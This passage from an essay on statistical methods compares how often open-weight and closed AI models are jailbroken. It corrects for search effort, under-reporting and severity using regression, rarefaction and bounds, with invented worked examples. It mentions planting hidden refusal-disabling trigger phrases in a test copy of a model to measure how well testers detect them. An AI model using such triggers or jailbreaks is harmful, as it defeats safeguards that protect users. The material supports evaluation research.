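4. Estimate what share of the flaws they found became public.
5. Compare the models at the same amount of effort.
6. Weight the flaws by severity.
7. Give a range for each model instead of a single figure.
8. Decline to rank the models if the ranges overlap.

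### Choosing the systems and merging reports

A count of distinct jailbreaks can measure how easily the safeguards fail, but expected harm also depends on how people use the model. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calculates expected loss as the chance of a failure, times the chance that a failure leads to harm, times the average severity of the harm. In one of the paper's invented examples, a lender's AI system makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 3% of them wrong. If 85% of the errors take effect before anyone catches them, the lender has 25.5 incidents a month. If human reviewers let only 15% through, it has 4.5. Because the same model can cause more than five times as many incidents in one setting as in another, a comparison of harm has to specify the setting as well as the model's version and filters.

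The rule for merging reports has to be the same for every model. Since no rule is clearly right for jailbreaks, an analyst can try both a strict rule and a loose one to see whether the ranking changes.

### The count as an equation

Once the duplicates are merged, the expected number of reports is the hours of searching, times the flaws found per hour, times the share of finds that become public. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

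log E[reports] = log(effort) + log(reporting probability) + model effect

E[reports] is the average number of reports there would be if people repeated the same search many times. The model effect is the natural logarithm of the number of flaws searchers find per hour. If it is 0.69 higher for one model than another, searchers find flaws in the first model twice as fast, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

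An equation of this kind is called a Poisson regression if it assumes that reports arrive independently. Jailbreaks often come in clusters because one new technique can lead to several finds, and the counts then vary more than a Poisson regression allows. A negative binomial regression accounts for the extra variation, so its error margins are more accurate.

The equation assumes that twice as many hours of searching produce twice as many finds. This is roughly true only early in a search.

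A more serious difficulty is that we can't separate the model effect from the reporting probability using the counts alone. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out that one can always explain a count by assuming that every case was reported. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) deals with the same problem in tuberculosis data from Brazil, where a region with few recorded cases might have little tuberculosis or poor reporting. Collecting more counts of the same kind doesn't help, because any two explanations fit equally well if the number of true cases multiplied by the reporting probability is the same in both.

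Stoner and colleagues describe two ways to deal with incomplete reporting. One is to find some places where reporting is known to be complete. The other, which they used, is to supply an informed range for the average reporting rate. The World Health Organization had estimated that Brazil detected between 84% and 91% of its cases, depending on the year. They used the share of patients who began treatment within a day as a sign of how well-resourced local surveillance was, to help explain differences between regions.

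They also warn that the method alone can't show whether a variable affects the disease or only its reporting. This matters for AI because open weights probably affect both a model's weaknesses and the chance that people report them. An analyst who simply added "open or closed" to the regression would get one number that mixed the two effects. Controlled tests such as FAR.AI's are the closest AI has to complete reporting, since the testers record every success they detect.

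### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, after merging duplicates | 60 | 20 |
| Hours of searching | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of finds reported | 50% | 20% |
| Estimated finds | 120 | 100 |
| Estimated finds per hour | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The open-weight model has three times as many reports as the closed model, but only slightly more finds after correcting for reporting. Dividing finds by hours spent searching reverses the ranking, and searchers seem to find flaws in the closed model five times as fast. In the regression, the model effects are log 0.02 (about −3.9) for the open-weight model and log 0.1 (about −2.3) for the closed model.

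The last step of that calculation, dividing flaws by hours, is unreliable. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in two places but have searched one for longer. *Models and estimators linking individual-based and sample-based rarefaction, extrapolation and comparison* (Colwell, Chao and colleagues, 2012) says that simple ratios of species to effort "should never be relied upon". New species become harder to find as a survey continues, so a longer search lowers the ratio. Dividing flaws by hours likewise makes the most heavily searched model look safer than it is.

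Suppose 35 of the open-weight model's 60 reports came from its first 1,000 hours. The next 5,000 hours produced only 25 reports, so the rate fell from 35 to 5 per 1,000 hours. If finders reported half of the flaws they found throughout, they found 70 in the first 1,000 hours, compared with 100 in the closed model. The closed model still looks worse, but by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 5.

Even this estimate assumes that finders were as likely to publish early as later. If they were more likely to publish early, while the model was in the news, 35 reports would represent fewer than 70 finds.

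### Rarefaction

Comparing the models at 1,000 hours each is a simple version of rarefaction, a method that ecologists have used for more than 50 years. Suppose one naturalist catches 6,000 beetles and another catches 1,000. To compare the two catches, an ecologist draws 1,000 beetles at random from the larger one, counts the species, repeats the draw many times and averages the counts. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the same statistical framework to software by treating bugs as species to be discovered.

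For a model searched for 6,000 hours, the ecologist's method would use a log of every hour in which someone encountered each flaw. A flaw encountered in k different hours has a chance of about 1 − (5/6)^k of appearing in a random 1,000 of those hours. That chance is 17% for k = 1, 60% for k = 5 and 84% for k = 10. If the log contained 20 flaws with k = 1, 10 with k = 5 and 30 with k = 10, the expected number in 1,000 hours would be about 34.

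Random draws have an advantage over taking the first 1,000 hours, because the order of discovery is partly luck. *Using museum specimens to estimate broad-scale species richness* illustrates this with two simulated collections from identical communities. By chance, the first part of the larger collection contained fewer species than the whole smaller one.

But drawing hours at random works only if the record includes repeat finds of the same flaw, which public lists of jailbreaks usually leave out. If each of the 60 flaws appears only once, a random sixth of the hours will contain about 10 of them, the same as dividing 60 by 6, so the method doesn't correct for early finds being easier. With such a list, an analyst has to use the dates and count the flaws found in the first 1,000 hours.

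Random draws also treat early and late hours as interchangeable, although jailbreakers learn from one another and get better tools. A closed model released a year after the open-weight one may face techniques in its first hour that nobody knew when people first searched the open-weight model. Matching the calendar period as well as the number of hours would reduce this problem.

In ecology, the evidence for rarefaction is good. Schloss (2024) tested it in *Rarefaction is currently the best approach to control for uneven sequencing effort*, using simulated data based on microbes from 12 environments. In one test, all the communities came from the same source, but he put the more heavily sampled half in one group and the rest in another. Only rarefaction consistently kept the rate of false differences at the intended 5% for every kind of measure he tested. Comparisons of open-weight and closed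 models may produce false differences in the same way if people have searched most of the open-weight models more heavily than the closed ones.

In 2014, critics called a related method "statistically inadmissible" because it discards valid data. Schloss replies that they drew only one random subset instead of averaging over many. In *Rarefaction is better than robust Aitchison PCA*, Schloss (2026) again found that rarefaction did better than rival methods. But his simulations drew genetic sequences at random, whereas jailbreakers choose what to try next. The results are stronger evidence for equalising effort than for any particular correction for jailbreaks.

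Equal hours may also be the wrong basis for comparison. *Quantifying biodiversity* (Gotelli and Colwell, 2001) describes a hypothetical comparison of old forest with young forest. The young forest has more tree species per plot, but it also has more trees per plot. In samples with equal numbers of trees, the old forest has more species. Likewise, testers may make many more attempts in an hour on a cheap, fast model than on an expensive one. Equal hours, equal attempts and equal spending could each give a different ranking, so an analyst should choose the unit that best matches the attacker in question.

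Gotelli and Colwell add that two curves can cross, so the ranking may depend on the amount of effort. A model with a few very easy flaws could look worse than another after 100 hours and better after 1,000. Publishing the comparison at several levels of effort would show this. Extrapolating beyond the available data is riskier. Colwell and colleagues found that it gave reasonable results up to about two or three times the original sample. By that standard, one might estimate what 2,000 hours on the closed model would produce, but not what 6,000 would.

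### Ranges and severity

The example so far treats the reporting probabilities as known. Suppose the evidence shows only that finders report between 40% and 60% of their finds for the open-weight model and between 20% and 50% for the closed one. At 1,000 hours each, the estimates are:

- Open-weight model: 35/0.6 to 35/0.4, or 58 to 88 finds
- Closed model: 20/0.5 to 20/0.2, or 40 to 100 finds

The second range contains the first, so these data don't justify a ranking. The closed model looked worse earlier only because the calculation used the lowest value in its reporting range.

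Chance widens the ranges further. If reports arrive independently, a count of 35 is compatible with a long-run average of about 24 to 49, and a count of 20 with an average of about 12 to 31. Combining these limits with the reporting ranges gives 41 to 122 finds for the open-weight model and 24 to 154 for the closed one.

Even when the ranges overlap, an analyst may still be able to rank the models by knowing how their reporting probabilities compare. The closed model has more finds whenever the open-weight model's reporting probability is more than 1.75 times as high as the closed model's, because 35/20 = 1.75. If a survey of researchers showed that they were at least twice as likely to publish a flaw in an open-weight model, then, leaving chance aside, the closed model would have at least 14% more finds, even if nobody knew either probability exactly.

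An analyst should correct for reporting before applying severity weights, such as those based on Anthropic's scale. Each severity level needs its own correction, because non-disclosure agreements are likely to hide serious jailbreaks more often than minor ones. Suppose a closed model has 18 minor reports and 2 serious ones, with reporting probabilities of 30% and 10%. The corrected figures are 60 minor finds and 20 serious ones. Using the overall rate of 25% for both would give 72 and 8, undercounting the serious finds by more than half.

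### How much hidden bias would change the answer?

When nobody can give even a rough range for the reporting probability, an analyst can instead calculate how much hidden bias it would take to overturn a result. Srivastava and Sah propose two tools for doing this with AI incident databases, Manski bounds and the E-value, but leave the calculations to future work.

Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski, come from filling in the missing data in the most extreme ways possible. Suppose 100 teams try to jailbreak a model, and 60 of them publish their results, including 30 successes. If the other 40 all failed, the success rate was 30%. If they all succeeded, it was 70%. We can't narrow this range without assumptions about the teams that didn't publish.

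A count of finds has no natural maximum, so the analyst also has to assume a limit on the share that stays hidden. This table applies different limits to the 35 and 20 reports from the first 1,000 hours, ignoring chance:

| Largest share of finds that could be hidden | Open-weight model | Closed model | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35–44 | 20–25 | Open-weight model has more |
| 40% | 35–58 | 20–33 | Open-weight model has more |
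| 60% | 35–88 | 20–50 | None |
| 80% | 35–175 | 20–100 | None |

If more than about 43% of the closed model's finds could be hidden, its true total might exceed 35, and the ranking would no longer be reliable. A reader who thinks non-disclosure agreements hide most finds should reject the ranking, even if they accept the rest of the analysis.

The E-value, which comes from epidemiology, applies to a ratio between two groups. It measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both the group and the outcome to explain the whole difference:

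E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the observed ratio, here 35/20 = 1.75, so the E-value is about 2.9. If the hidden factor is fame, it could explain the whole difference if it were at least 2.9 times as common among open-weight models and also multiplied the number of reports by at least 2.9. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

The E-value makes the result look more robust than it is, because disclosure rules can be completely tied to openness, while fame is only loosely tied to it. If every closed model in the comparison had a non-disclosure agreement and no open-weight model did, the agreements would only have to reduce reporting by a factor of 1.75 to account for the difference. The plain ratio is therefore a better guide than the E-value for biases that come from how companies release models.

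The E-value should also allow for chance. With counts this small, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.01 to 3.03. At the lower end, the E-value is only 1.1, so a very slight bias would be enough to explain a ratio that low.

### Where the inputs could come from

Some of the data on search effort needed for these corrections already exist. Gray Swan counts the messages in its contests, the UK AI Security Institute measures its experts' hours, and FAR.AI records its spending. Bounty programmes could ask participants to log their hours, including those that produced nothing. The developer of a closed model could also count the queries that bounty participants send through its API.

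Search effort is harder to measure for open-weight models. Download counts are as crude a measure of searching as they are of use. Surveys of researchers and logs from companies that host the models would be better, but both would miss people who search in private.

A developer can estimate the chance that testers find a flaw by planting flaws. Leverett and colleagues describe this approach in software security, where a company adds vulnerabilities and checks how many its testers find. An AI developer could train 20 hidden phrases that switch off refusals into a test copy of its model. If its testers found 5, their chance of finding such a flaw would be about 25%, though with only 20 planted flaws the true figure could be from 9% to 49%. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

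The overlap between what two teams find is another source, though it has the weaknesses of capture-recapture. Leverett and colleagues mention a version in which the developer waits to fix the flaws the first team finds until a second team has searched, so that both teams search for the same set of flaws.

Estimating the reporting probability requires comparing private records with public ones. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws makes a rough comparison possible. By early November, there were about 14 public advisories for every 100 findings the company had reported to maintainers. That figure will probably rise as maintainers work through the backlog, and one advisory can cover several findings. A similar ledger for jailbreaks would remove much of the guesswork from this procedure.

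For exposure, companies could publish more figures like OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, which doesn't reveal anyone's conversations.

### What developers and evaluators would have to publish

| Who | What to publish | What it helps estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty programmes | Hours, queries and participants for each model, including people who found nothing | Search effort |
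| Developers | Valid reports received and the number later made public, by severity | Reporting probability |
| Developers and hosting companies | Monthly use of each version, and downloads of open weights | Exposure |
| Evaluators | The date, model version, settings and result of every attempt, including failures and repeats | Finds at equal effort |
| Evaluators | The automated judge's error rates for each model and attack method | True success rates |
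| Incident databases | Rules for merging and accepting reports, and the dates of any changes | Distinct flaws |

Later analysts often can't repair a comparison without detailed logs. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed research on jailbreaks and found that papers often defined success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the published code. For their own case study, they had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

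Srivastava and Sah also recommend recording near misses, which are failures caught before they cause harm. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting these. For a chatbot, a near miss could be a harmful answer that the output filter blocked. A model with many such answers depends heavily on its filter, even if the public record shows no failures.

Most of these figures are totals or error rates, which developers could publish without helping attackers. Logs of individual attempts are more sensitive, but evaluators could publish them without the prompts and replies, or share the full versions only with approved researchers.

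### Can a guessed correction be worse than none?

A bad correction may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose finders report 30% of their finds for both models in the example. The equal-effort counts, 35 for the open-weight model and 20 for the closed model, then rank the models correctly. An analyst who guesses reporting rates of 50% and 20% gets corrected counts of 70 and 100, and wrongly concludes that the closed model is worse.

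However, leaving the counts uncorrected also relies on a guess, that the reporting probabilities are equal. If r is the true ratio of the higher probability to the lower, correcting by a guessed ratio brings the comparison closer to the truth, in proportional terms, when the guess is between 1 and r². If finders are 2.5 times as likely to report flaws in the open-weight model, any guess between 1 and 6.25 improves on no correction. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, the guess has to be between 1 and 1.44. Correcting with a rough guess is therefore sensible when there is good evidence of a large bias in a known direction, and risky when the bias may be small.

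The objection gets stronger as the number of guesses grows. Suppose an analyst corrects for three things, each known only to within a factor of 2, and the errors are independent. The result is uncertain by a factor of about 3.3, so if the estimate is 100 flaws, the true number could be anywhere from 30 to 330. Someone with a favourite model could also choose guesses that make it look safer than the others. Analysts can limit this by setting their ranges before they see the counts and by publishing the raw figures next to the corrected ones.

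Using ranges instead of single guesses mostly answers the objection. In the example, a reporting rate of 30% for both models falls outside the 40% to 60% range assumed for the open-weight model. That range is wrong, but the analyst still avoids a false ranking because the two models' ranges overlap. Ranges that are both wrong and too narrow could still mislead the analyst.

Because of this caution, the procedure will often produce no ranking. Mengesha and colleagues accept this kind of limitation in their own method. If the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, they don't estimate it and treat the lack of adequate evidence as a finding.

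Even when we can't rank the models, we can sometimes identify the figure that would settle the question. In the example, that figure is the closed model's reporting probability. If the developer's records showed that it was between 20% and 22%, the closed model would have 91 to 100 finds, more than the open-weight model's 58 to 88. If it was between 35% and 50%, the closed model would have 40 to 57, fewer than the open-weight model. The developer could calculate this probability from the number of valid reports it has received, the number that became public, and an estimate of the finds that nobody reported to it.
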